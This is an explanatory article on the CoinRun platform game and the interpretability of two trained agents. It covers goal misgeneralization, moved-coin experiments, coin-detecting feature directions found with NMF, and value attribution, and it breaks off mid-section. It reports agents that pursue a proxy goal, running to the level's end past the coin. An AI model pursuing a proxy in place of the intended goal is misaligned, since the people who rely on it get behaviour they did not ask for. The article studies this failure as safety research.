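# Feature-level interpretability of CoinRun agents that ignore the coin

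## The game, the agent and the two networks that were studied

CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers at OpenAI built in 2018 to test how well agents cope with levels they have never played. A neural network controls a small character, which starts at the left of the level and has to reach a coin at the far right. It earns a reward only for touching the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a trained agent usually runs past the coin when someone moves it, which has made the game a standard example in AI safety research. A team looking inside a similar network had already found, in 2020, a feature that detects coins and appears to raise the network's estimate of its own success.

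### The game

The rules come from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018). A program generates each level from a number, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same level and the supply of new levels is practically endless. The program first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. The obstacles include stationary buzzsaws and enemies that pace back and forth, and there are also chasms with lava at the bottom. Touching any of these kills the character. The character can safely walk past boxes or land on top of them. An episode ends when the character dies, when it touches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

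In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a tall wall (the end wall). At every step the agent receives one 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on the character, so the view scrolls as the character moves and shows only the nearby part of the level. The coin and the end wall therefore enter the image late, from the right, and at about the same time. The coin never reaches the left half of the image, because the episode ends when the character touches it.

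CoinRun generates levels to stop agents from memorising them. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a network on only 100 levels, it solved 99% of those but 67% of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the two figures were almost equal, at about 98%. A network trained on enough levels has evidently learned something general about jumping over saws and landing on platforms. But while the generator varied the terrain and obstacles, it kept the coin in the same place, however many levels it made.

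In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) included a revised CoinRun in Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games. To measure what an agent could score in each game without seeing it, they trained agents with the screen masked out. In CoinRun, where the only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, the blind agent averaged 5 points, so it reached the coin in about half of all levels without seeing it.

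### The network and its two outputs

Both networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the image, and at each position every filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. Negative sums become zero. The grid of numbers that one filter produces is called a channel, and each number is an activation. A large activation means that the filter's pattern is present at that position. The next layer applies its own filters to all the channels of the previous layer, so it can respond to larger and more complex patterns. For example, an earlier layer might respond to a grey edge and a later one to a whole buzzsaw. Pooling steps between layers shrink the grids. The final layers are dense, which means that every unit takes input from all the units of the previous layer.

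Both networks have an actor and a critic. The actor, or policy, gives a probability for each possible action (left, right, jump and so on), and the agent randomly draws its next move from those probabilities. The critic gives a single number, the value estimate, which is a forecast of future reward. The final layer of the 2020 network has ten units, nine for the actions and one for the critic, and the actor and critic share all earlier layers. In the 2022 agent, they also sit on top of shared convolutional layers.

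Training is by reinforcement learning, which means that nobody shows the agent the right moves. It plays, and the training algorithm makes moves more or less probable depending on how they turned out. The algorithm in both cases was proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. One round of it goes roughly as follows:

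1. The agent plays for a stretch of 256 steps, in many copies of the game at once.
2. For each step the algorithm computes a surprise, δ = r + γV(next) − V(now), where r is the reward at that step, V is the critic's estimate before and after it, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. A positive δ means that things went better than the critic had forecast.
3. It adds up the surprises from each step onward, giving later ones less weight. The sum is the advantage of the action the agent took at that step.
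4. It adjusts the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less so. It also limits the size of the adjustment: once an action's probability has moved about 20% in the favoured direction, the objective offers nothing for moving it further.
5. In the same adjustment it pulls the critic's forecasts towards the returns the agent obtained, by penalising the squared error.

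A small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out encourages exploration. The round then repeats with the updated network until the agent has played hundreds of millions of steps or more.

The critic helps to train the actor but does not choose actions. The agent never compares the value estimates of several moves to pick the highest, and after training it would play exactly as before if the critic's output unit were deleted. A feature-level finding about what raises the value estimate is therefore primarily a finding about the critic.

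The two outputs are still not independent. The critic's forecasts are used to calculate every advantage, so they affect which actions training reinforces. The outputs also share layers. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes sharing as the usual arrangement for agents that learn from images: features learned for one output may be useful to the other, but the same layers have to serve two objectives, which can require changes of different sizes and directions. If a shared layer contains a coin detector, its presence doesn't show whether it formed mostly because it improves the critic's forecasts, with the actor making little use of it, or mostly because it helps the actor, with the critic making little use of it.

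### Why the value estimate is a discounted chance of success

The general definition, as in Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, is that the value of a state is the expected sum of discounted future rewards:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

In most games this sum combines many kinds of reward. In CoinRun the only term that can be nonzero is the reward for touching the coin. If that reward counts as 1, the sum is γ^T when the agent touches the coin T steps from now, and 0 when it never does. The value is the average of this sum over all possible outcomes, so it is the probability of reaching the coin, discounted for delay.

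Both networks used a discount factor of 0.999, which Cobbe and colleagues chose because a very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. An agent certain to reach the coin has a value of 0.95 if it is 50 steps away and 0.61 if it is 500 steps away. An agent 100 steps away with a 90% chance of surviving has a value of about 0.81. With the more common factor of 0.99, a coin 500 steps away would add less than 0.01 to the value, so the critic would have almost nothing to predict at the start of a long level. The 2022 agent trained on normalized rewards, so its critic's output is on a different scale but can be interpreted the same way.

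The critic's estimate should climb steadily even on a perfectly safe run, because the end is getting closer. Anything in the image that indicates closeness to the end therefore helps the critic predict success, and in training the end wall indicates it about as well as the coin does. The critic predicts the success of this particular agent, which can differ from what a perfect player would achieve in the same position.

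### Goal misgeneralization

An agent shows goal misgeneralization when it keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a proxy, something that coincides with the rewarded outcome in training but not in testing. In CoinRun, the rewarded outcome is touching the coin, and the obvious proxy is reaching the right-hand end of the level.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this failure from specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in the objective its designers wrote. CoinRun rewards the agent only for getting the coin, as its designers intended, so the reward is not at fault. The failure also differs from ordinary incompetence, where an agent might fall into the first lava pit whenever the coin was somewhere unusual. That agent would have failed to generalize its capabilities, and we would not say it had a wrong goal.

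In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level never penalizes pursuing the proxy. They prove that if the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the optimum, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still count as successfully trained. In CoinRun, that share is essentially zero when the coin is always at the end wall. The theorem shows only that the wrong goal is possible. Which goal an agent learns depends on which is easier to learn with the given network and training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn the proxy when it depends on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback than the true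 goal.

All of these definitions concern behaviour. Langosco and colleagues write that the agent "appears to optimize a different reward", and their formal definition tests whether its path through a level is more probable under some goal-directed agent than under an arbitrary rule for reacting to inputs. They concede that this calculation soon becomes intractable outside small grid worlds. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, still use the term in this behavioural sense. It does not require the network to represent the goal anywhere, so it leaves open what one should expect to find inside the network.

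### Two networks and two versions of the game

Most of what is known about the internals of CoinRun agents comes from two networks. One team built the first, the 2020 network, to be interpretable. Langosco and colleagues trained the second, the 2022 agent, mainly to study its behaviour.

| | The 2020 network | The 2022 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 5, in a plain stack | 15, IMPALA-style, with residual connections |
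| Training | about 2 billion time steps | 200 million time steps |
| Training levels | newly generated as training went on | 100,000 |
| Version of CoinRun | original | Procgen |
| Velocity painted in the image | yes | no |
| Actions | 9 | 15 |
| Memory of earlier images | none | none |

The IMPALA design is named after the training system of Espeholt and colleagues and is still the usual choice for Procgen games. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three stages with 16, 32 and 32 channels. Each stage has one convolutional layer, a pooling step and two residual blocks of two convolutional layers each, for a total of fifteen convolutional layers. A residual block adds its input to its output, so information can bypass the layers inside it.

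The 2020 network is a simplified version of this design. It has no residual connections, so everything has to pass through every layer, and it has only five convolutional layers. As a result, the features that respond to objects appear to be concentrated in the third convolutional layer, 2b, whereas a deeper network would have spread them over several layers and mixed them with less readable ones. The finished agent still failed only about one level in 200. However, these simplifications make the network whose features are easiest to read an unusual one.

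The versions of the game also differ in whether they show the character's velocity. A player without memory needs this information because a single image doesn't show whether the character is rising or falling. The original game paints two small squares in the top left corner of every image, one for horizontal velocity and one for vertical. The first ranges from black at full speed left to white at full speed right, and the second from black at full speed down to white at full speed up. The Procgen version leaves the squares out, and Cobbe and colleagues judge that this makes the game significantly harder.

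Findings about one network therefore need not hold for the other. The 2022 agent had a tenth of the training, three times as many convolutional layers and no direct reading of its own speed, and any of these differences could change which cues it learned to rely on. If someone runs the 2020 network on Procgen levels with the coin moved, the velocity squares will also be missing, so a change in the network's activations could come from either difference.

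## How often the agent misses a moved coin

Langosco and colleagues tested what the 2022 agent had learned to pursue by running it on moved-coin levels, where the coin is at a random spot the character can reach instead of beside the end wall. The rest of the game is the same, but the agent had never seen these particular levels.

The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents from ten random seeds and saw the same behaviour in all of them.

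Reaching the end of the level without the coin doesn't finish the episode, so an agent that has passed the coin gains nothing by staying there. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) show an agent that keeps jumping up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin is still visible behind it, even though going back to the left would have won the level.

### Two kinds of failure

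An agent can fail to get the coin because it plays badly or because it is heading somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues count these cases separately. A level counts as a capability failure if the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and as goal misgeneralization if the agent reaches the end without getting the coin.

Langosco and colleagues (2022) counted capability failures on training levels, where the coin usually lies at the end, and goal misgeneralization on moved-coin levels. The two percentages therefore don't add up to a total failure rate. Neither includes deaths on moved-coin levels, so they can't show whether moving the coin also makes the agent die more often. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, described both counts as coming from moved-coin levels.

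Another way to separate bad play from a wrong goal is to measure how often the agent reaches the proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this in a maze game where a mouse has to find cheese. They recorded how often the mouse reached the corner where the cheese usually lay in training, though they never rewarded it for doing so. In CoinRun, the equivalent proxy goal is the end of the level.

These counts don't show what the agent heads for instead of the coin. Running right and heading for the end wall look the same on moved-coin levels, and researchers can distinguish them only by using a wall that the agent can pass through.

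### How much variation in training prevents the failure

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, placing the coin randomly in a different share of each agent's training levels, from 0 to 20%. They tested every agent on levels where the coin was always moved. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further.

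With 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels. An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into many moved coins on its way. If it hits about half of them, it loses only about 1% of the reward available in training. These levels probably influence training more than their number suggests, because an agent that misses the coin can spend the rest of the episode at the wall, which takes far longer than a good run. Even so, the incentive to go after the coin is weak, and it had a strong effect on what the agent learned. This makes it hard to argue that the network can't detect the coin, or that the algorithm has trouble teaching an agent to go after it.

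Shah and colleagues, at DeepMind, replicated the failure with a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network that has a memory of earlier images, which the 2022 agent lacks. They could also set how far along the level the coin might lie. Their program picked a horizontal position and dropped the coin there until it landed on something solid. They trained ten agents for each setting and ran each agent for 1,000 episodes.

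Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level typically ran past a coin placed in the middle. This failure is not specific to PPO, and it does not depend on the agent forgetting a coin as soon as it leaves the screen. But when Shah and colleagues spread the training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level, the agents learned to collect the coin wherever it was, including in the first 80%, where no training coin had been. An agent that had only learned a vaguer location, such as "somewhere near the end", would not have done this.

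Langosco and colleagues moved a few coins a long way, and Shah and colleagues moved many coins a short way. Both changes produced a large improvement. A little variation isn't always enough, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in a maze where the cheese lay at random within a region in the upper right corner. Enlarging the region improved performance on mazes with the cheese anywhere, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. CoinRun agents seem to stop relying on the proxy unusually easily.

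### How many coins the agent hits by accident

A moved coin often lies on or near the path to the end of the level, so an agent can collect many coins without trying. To tell whether the coin influences the agent's movements at all, we need to know how many coins it would collect if it ignored them.

Keshari (2026) found in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that completely random play averaged 3.28 points out of 10 in ordinary CoinRun on the easy setting, so it reached the coin in about a third of the levels, even with the coin at the far end. Briefly trained agents averaged 5.72 when they drew each move from the actor's probabilities, as CoinRun agents normally do. The same agents averaged 3.57, about the level of chance, when they always took the most probable move. A collection rate therefore means little without a baseline from the same levels, at the same difficulty and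 with the same way of choosing moves.

As a baseline, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see, which gives the miss rate to expect from an agent that ignores the coin. They report that their agent's rate of goal misgeneralization on moved-coin levels was slightly lower than this baseline, even when the coin was always at the end of the level in training.

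This could mean that the coin still attracts the agent a little, but it could also result from how Langosco and colleagues count goal misgeneralization. They require the agent to reach the end, so if seeing a coin in an unfamiliar place sometimes led it to die or get stuck, the rate would fall even if the agent collected no more coins. They do not explain the remark.

Armstrong and colleagues instead measured how often an agent collected the coin. They trained a standard agent on as many levels and for as many time steps as the 2022 agent, then ran it on 50,000 moved-coin levels. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. An untrained baseline policy, which randomly cycles between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down, collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong works with the company Aligned AI, and the paper promotes the company's own remedy for goal misgeneralization, which looks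 more impressive the closer the standard agent is to the baseline. The standard agent's result is still useful because it is a simple measurement on a large sample.

With 50,000 levels, the sampling error of each percentage is only about 0.2 points, so the 3.63-point gap is unlikely to be luck. Armstrong and colleagues find it plausible that the whole gap arises because the agent learned to avoid enemies, lava and getting stuck. They also watched the agent play and saw it continue right past the coin. However, the gap was measured on a single trained agent, and another training run might give a somewhat different gap.

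Making the coin invisible leaves the agent's survival skills intact and removes only its sight of the coin. If it then collects fewer coins, seeing the coin must have been affecting its moves. The other baseline, a policy that cycles through rightward moves, has neither the skill nor the sight, so an advantage over it could come from either. Skill can also make an agent miss coins. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) shows a trained agent jumping over a coin in the middle of a level, where a less skilled one might have run into it by accident. The 3.63 points therefore don't measure how strongly the coin attracts the agent, and they aren't strictly an upper limit on that attraction either.

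The remaining 41% includes levels in which the agent died or stalled, so it is also not a rate of goal misgeneralization in Langosco and colleagues' sense. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, the agent stays to the left of some enemies and never gets near the coin. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one in the 2022 paper. They add that one of that paper's authors confirmed that the baselines differed but considered their way of scoring reasonable.

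The cleanest evidence on whether the coin still attracts the agents comes from Shah and colleagues. They took agents trained with the coin at the end of the level and found that their average reward was nearly the same whether the coin was visible or invisible. This directly compares coins collected, so deaths can't distort it as they might distort a count of missed coins. Shah and colleagues conclude that the agents hit the coin by chance as they move to the end of the level. With ten agents and 1,000 episodes each, an effect of about one percentage point could still go unnoticed.

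This result mildly contradicts Langosco and colleagues' remark, but both could be right because the networks and algorithms were different. Any remaining attraction to the coin must add few collections compared with the number that happen by accident. An agent that ignores the coin could still collect it nearly 60% of the time.

Trinh and colleagues found something similar without counting coins. They trained a PPO agent on ordinary levels, ran it on moved-coin levels with 1,000 seeds, and let it hand control to a second agent whenever its action probabilities were unusually uncertain. It rarely did so when the coin came into view, which suggests that it was not torn between getting the coin and running on. It handed over control most often at the far right wall, where the coin is in ordinary levels. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realise there that the coin is missing. A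 simpler explanation is that training never prepared it for reaching the wall without finding a coin, since every successful training episode ended when it touched the coin there.

Trinh and colleagues' study appears to be the latest direct rerun of the moved-coin test, so the CoinRun rates still come from the studies from 2021 to 2024. Newer work has mostly turned to wider questions. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for training methods that prevent the failure, using mazes and a game of keys and chests. In 2026, Brown and Young trained agents in over 100 ways and tested each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments to see whether an agent's training predicts which goal it will pursue.

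### The 2020 network also ignores the coin

All these agents are different from the 2020 network in which the coin feature was first found. Perhaps that network, which had a readable coin detector, would have gone after a moved coin, and only the later agents would have run past it. That would reconcile the two findings.

The moved-coin study tested the published 2020 network on its moved-coin levels, and the network behaved just like the study's own agent. It ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it, and went right to the end of the level.

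The check was informal and did not report how often the agent collected the coin. The moved-coin levels also lacked the velocity squares, because they use the Procgen version of the game. But a network that needed the squares to play would probably fall into lava or get stuck, and this one kept reaching the end of the level. It had trained for much longer than the 2022 agent but had not learned to go after the coin either.

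## How object features were found in the network

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found the coin detector in the 2020 network through a general search for features, described in *Understanding RL Vision*. They recorded the activity of one layer while the agent played, compressed the recordings into a few feature directions (weighted combinations of the layer's channels), and then looked at what was on the screen when each direction responded most strongly. The compression is automatic, but the labels, including "coin", are human judgements about a small number of image patches, all from ordinary levels rather than moved-coin levels.

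### From game frames to feature directions

Hilton and colleagues analyzed layer 2b. The one pooling step before it halves the width and height of the 64 by 64 image, so the layer has a grid of about 32 by 32 positions, with 32 channels at each. Given the filter sizes, each activation depends on a 24 by 24 pixel window, which is large enough to contain an object and some of its surroundings but covers only a small part of the screen.

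The procedure has five steps:

1. Let the trained agent play and save a few thousand frames, spaced well apart.
2. Run each frame through the network and record all the activations in layer 2b.
3. Arrange them in one large table, in which each row is one position in one frame and each of the 32 columns is a channel. With 3,000 frames, the table has about three million rows.
4. Compress the table with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), here into 16 directions.
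5. For each direction, find the frames and positions with the strongest response, cut out the patch of the frame at that position, and write a label by hand. These patches are the dataset examples. A cap on the number of examples from any one position keeps them varied.

The factorization in step 4 is

A ≈ S D, where no entry of S or D is negative.

A is the table of activations. Each row of D gives the weights of the 32 channels in one direction. S has one row per position and one column per direction, and each entry scores how strongly that direction is present at that position. Standard software picks S and D to minimize the squared difference between A and the product SD.

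Suppose a layer had only three channels and we recorded four positions:

| At the position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Score on D₁ | Score on D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Part of a coin | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A buzzsaw | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A coin next to a buzzsaw | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The directions D₁ = (2, 1, 0) and D₂ = (0, 0, 1) reproduce the three channel columns exactly. The last row, for example, is 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 1) = (4, 2, 3). NMF receives only the channel columns. It groups channels 1 and 2 because they rise and fall together, and a person then has to look at the frames to discover that this happens when there is a coin.

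NMF can separate two things only if they sometimes occur apart. If every coin in a game had a wall next to it and there were no other walls, a fourth channel that responded to walls would have a column that rose and fell with the coin columns. NMF could then combine all three channels into one direction without losing accuracy. CoinRun also has walls with no coin next to them, which can help NMF separate walls from coins.

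NMF allows no negative numbers, which suits this network because its convolutional layers never produce a negative activation. The constraint also makes the directions easier to interpret, because a method that can subtract can describe a coin as one broad pattern minus another, neither of which means much alone. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) introduced this use of NMF on an image classifier. It reports that the resulting groups of channels represent the activations less efficiently than unconstrained groups would, but seem more independent and more meaningful. That work factored each image separately, so each group applied to only one image, whereas Hilton and colleagues pooled thousands of frames to find directions that apply to every frame.

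In the 2020 network, the directions were close to one-hot, which means that nearly all of a direction's weight falls on a single channel. The "coin feature" is therefore roughly one of the 32 channels in layer 2b, and NMF mostly served to pick out which channels to look at. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reported a similar result for a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for finding feature directions, on layers of 32 channels. Every interpretable feature they found was already present in a single channel, which matched the feature's meaning about as well or better. Small game-playing networks may simply represent features in single channels. In large language models, features tend to be spread over many neurons, and a relative of NMF has recently worked well there. In *Constructing Interpretable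 Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, it found features that steered the behaviour of three families of models better than those from sparse autoencoders.

The user chooses how many directions NMF returns, so 16 is not a count of the features the layer detects. If each direction is nearly a single channel, 16 directions cover only about half of the layer's channels. Hilton and colleagues also applied NMF to attributions instead of activations, which gives more weight to the channels that most affect the value estimate.

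### What the sixteen directions responded to

These are the hand-written labels, grouped by kind:

| Kind | Labels |
|---|---|
| Walls and platforms | short left-facing wall; long left-facing wall; left end of platform (two directions); right end of platform (two directions); step |
| Boxes | left edge of box; top left corner of box |
| Objects and characters | coin; buzzsaw; agent or enemy moving right |
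| Edge of the screen | top or right edge |
| Mixed | buzzsaw or platform; velocity squares or left edge of screen; left end of platform or bottom or right of screen (with a question mark) |

Most of the directions on the list respond to terrain. Several respond to the left side of something, which makes sense for an agent that approaches everything from the left. Lava has no direction, perhaps because the ends of platforms already show where a chasm begins. Enemies moving left are also missing, but they appeared when Hilton and colleagues applied NMF to attributions, so the network may detect objects that are not on the list.

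The network has separate directions for the coin and the long left-facing wall, and the second presumably responds to the end wall. The network therefore seems to have had separate detectors for the rewarded object and the landmark beside it, and its later layers could have used either or both.

The mixed labels show that a label based only on dataset examples can be incomplete. Every dataset example for the "buzzsaw or platform" feature contains a buzzsaw, but during play the feature often responds to platforms without one. Someone who had only the examples would have labeled it "buzzsaw" and been wrong about much of what it does. The toy table above shows how this can happen. A direction that responded to both coins and buzzsaws would score highest in the last row, where both are present, so its strongest examples would all contain coins even if coins contributed only a little to the score.

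The same could be true of the coin feature. If it responded weakly to coins and more strongly to something that usually lies next to them, its top examples would still be full of coins.

### What dataset examples can establish

Dataset examples show what was present when a feature responded strongly, which may not be what made it respond. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) attributes many of the method's problems to this difference between correlation and cause.

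The choice of dataset can change the label completely. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in a language model whose strongest examples in one set of sentences seemed to share a clear theme, the meanings of song titles. The same neuron's strongest examples in sentences from Wikipedia had nothing to do with song titles, and those in sentences from books suggested a third meaning. The paper recommends testing a label on several datasets.

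Hilton and colleagues took all their frames from an agent playing ordinary CoinRun, so every coin in them was near the end wall. The 24-pixel window of a position that responds to a coin may well include part of the wall too. The examples therefore can't show whether a feature responds to coins in general or only to coins beside walls.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) discusses the same problem in networks that recognize photographs, where researchers may label a neuron "cat" when it responds to cartons, because cats often sit in cartons. The remedy is to add contrastive examples, images that resemble the activating ones but produce only a weak response. A picture of a cat with no carton would expose the mistake. For CoinRun, the useful contrasts would be a coin far from any wall and an end wall with no coin, both of which occur in moved-coin levels but not in the ordinary game.

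Despite these doubts, the coin label is probably right about what the feature responds to most in ordinary levels, because the coin is small, brightly coloured and unlike the terrain, and a separate direction responds to long walls. The examples contain no information about how the feature responds to a coin in an unusual place.

### Why the network could not be made to draw its features

Generating an image from scratch is a well-known way to avoid misleading correlations in a dataset. In gradient-based feature visualization, a program starts from random noise and picks a channel. For each pixel, it calculates which small change in colour would raise the channel's activation, then changes all the pixels accordingly and repeats this many times. *Feature Visualization* (2017) made the technique popular with striking pictures from GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on photographs. The technique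 is attractive mainly because it can separate the causes of a channel's activation from things that merely accompany them. If a channel responds only to the coin, painting a wall next to the coin would not raise the activation.

The method would have been the obvious way to check the coin label in the 2020 network, but it mostly produced featureless clouds of colour. Hilton and colleagues got images comparable to those from GoogLeNet only for the first layer, which responds directly to simple patterns of pixels.

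Some trouble was to be expected. Without constraints, the method usually produces noise that excites the channel and resembles nothing in the real world, and much of the craft lies in choosing constraints that keep the image realistic. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) had already found that the usual constraints fail for agents trained on other video games and give images far outside anything the game could show. Hilton and colleagues tried several repairs:

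- They shifted the image randomly by a few pixels between steps, with both larger and smaller shifts than usual, so that only patterns that survive the shift would remain. Rotating and rescaling, two other common tricks, suit CoinRun less well because the game never shows its objects turned or resized.
- The images tended to fill with extreme colours, such as pure red or black, towards the middle. A penalty on the activations of the first layer shrank that region but did not otherwise help.
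- They changed what the program maximized. One version aimed for an exaggerated form of the layer's response to a real frame, and another used NMF directions in place of single channels.
- They retrained the network on more varied images, first with randomly generated artwork for the game's objects and then with noise added to the pixels. They also briefly tried adversarial training, which exposes a network to images altered to fool it.

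None of this noticeably improved the pictures. Hilton and colleagues suspect that CoinRun doesn't require much vision. A player can recognize the game's few objects from small configurations of pixels, so a network that relies on such shortcuts will do well on real frames. But the program searches through all possible images, almost none of which look like the game, and the network responds to those unpredictably. More varied artwork may not have helped because shortcuts were still good enough to win.

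One of their observations fits this explanation well. In one frame, the network incorrectly detected a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as a coin. A detector that checks a few pixels of the right colour might make this mistake, but one that relied on a full picture of a coin should not. A nearby wall may also make the network more likely to detect a coin, though a single frame is very weak evidence for that.

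This explanation is still a guess. Hilton and colleagues list the cause of the colour clouds as an open question, and they did not isolate the shortcuts.

Even if generated images had worked, they might not have established what a feature responds to. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) found in experiments with human participants that such images were only about as helpful as natural examples, and not much more helpful than no images, for understanding what causes a unit to respond. In CoinRun, researchers can also test this more directly, because they control the game and can put a coin anywhere and measure the response.

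### The coin feature, position by position

Step 3 of the procedure discards location, so each row of the table contains 32 activations without recording where in the frame they came from. Discarding location works for photographs, where a dog can be anywhere, but in a CoinRun frame the character and the velocity squares have fixed places. A channel can therefore have unrelated functions in different parts of the frame.

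Hilton and colleagues made a map for each feature. For each position in the grid, they found the frame where the feature responded most strongly at that position and put the patch from that frame at the same place in the map. They limited how often one frame could be reused and made patches with weak responses transparent.

In the map of the coin feature, the right half shows coins and the left half is mostly blank. The left half is blank because coins never appear there in the training game, so the map doesn't show how the feature would respond to a coin on the left. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so layer 2b would presumably respond to coins similarly on either side. The dense layers near the end of the network, however, have separate weights for different parts of the image, and they were never trained on frames with a coin on the left, which is where a moved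 coin appears after the agent has run past it.

The top left corner of the map contains white squares, which means that the coin feature also responds strongly to the horizontal velocity square when the character is running right at full speed. The label "coin" is therefore incomplete. This need not confuse the network in ordinary play, because no coin ever appears in that corner and later layers can tell the two signals apart by position. But anyone who adds up the feature's activity over the whole frame, without checking where it comes from, will count running speed as coins.

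### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found every other layer much harder to interpret than layer 2b. The earlier layers seemed mostly to contain memorized colour patterns, and the later ones responded to mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. They noticed that layer 2b deals with objects and their locations, which the level generator also varies, while the game's artwork and rules hardly change from level to level.

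From this, the researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis, which is that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. They argued for "only if" on the grounds that when the data vary little, a network can rely on memorized, special-purpose features that people can't interpret. They are less sure of the "if" part, because training doesn't favor features that don't help with the task, however much the data vary.

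The researchers first trained a network on only 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if it had memorized how many steps remained, and the features behind the estimate responded mainly to irrelevant background objects. The researchers then trained 14 networks, two for each of seven different numbers of levels. Two researchers independently rated eight features per network without knowing how many levels it had trained on. They judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense.

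| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable, average | Lowest and highest of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4% and 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6% and 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10% and 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24% and 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54% and 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75% and 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70% and 96% |

All the networks completed over 99% of their own training levels, so training performance would not have revealed differences between them. The ratings show a large trend, but they are rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 53% of the features interpretable and the other 9%. Interpretability also did not rise between 100 and 1,000 training levels, while the share of unseen levels completed rose by 11 percentage points.

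Hilton and colleagues admit two flaws besides the subjectivity. The raters could partly guess the number of training levels, because a smooth value estimate suggests memorization. The raters also stopped once the trend seemed clear, which biases the result towards the trend they had noticed. Hilton and colleagues call the results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

Hilton and colleagues tried training with more varied artwork, but this didn't make the features easier to visualize. The result counts against the simplest form of the idea that more varied training data makes features more interpretable. They suggest that variation may matter only when the network has to handle it to do the task.

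Adding training levels brought more layouts, but the coin was always at the end wall. The coin and the long wall have separate directions in layer 2b, probably because they look different and because other walls occur without coins. But training never rewarded the later layers for treating a coin and an end wall differently.

The ratings also could not have shown whether the agent was heading for the coin or the end wall. Both are signs of coming reward in training, so a rater would have approved of both features in either case.

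Cobbe and colleagues had already built a version of the game that breaks the pairing. In CoinRun-Platforms, several coins are scattered across the platforms of a larger level, and the agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps to collect them all. An agent that only ran right would do badly. Networks trained on this version would be a good comparison for the coin feature, but an imperfect one, because Cobbe and colleagues gave those agents a memory, which the 2020 network lacks, and did not paint velocity squares into their frames.

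## What attribution to the value estimate measures

A feature can respond to coins without affecting anything the network outputs. To find which features affected the 2020 network's value estimate, which is its estimate of its own success, Hilton and colleagues used attribution. This method divides the value estimate for a single frame among the activations of a layer. On ordinary levels, the coin feature usually received a positive share, which is the main evidence that a visible coin raises the value estimate. Whether this evidence also applies to coins in other places depends on what attribution calculates.

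### Integrated gradients for a hidden layer

Cut the network at layer 2b. Let A(x) be the layer's activations on a frame x, and let F be everything that comes after the layer, up to the critic's output. The value estimate is then

V(x) = F(A(x)).

A(x) contains about 32,000 numbers, and attribution gives each of them a share of the estimate.

The simplest way is to multiply each activation by its gradient, which is the rate at which the value estimate would change if that activation alone grew slightly. This would be exact if F were linear, but the estimate can be very sensitive to a weak activation and indifferent to any further increase. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small example:

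f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. A coin could also get no credit if the value estimate levelled off before the coin feature reached full strength.

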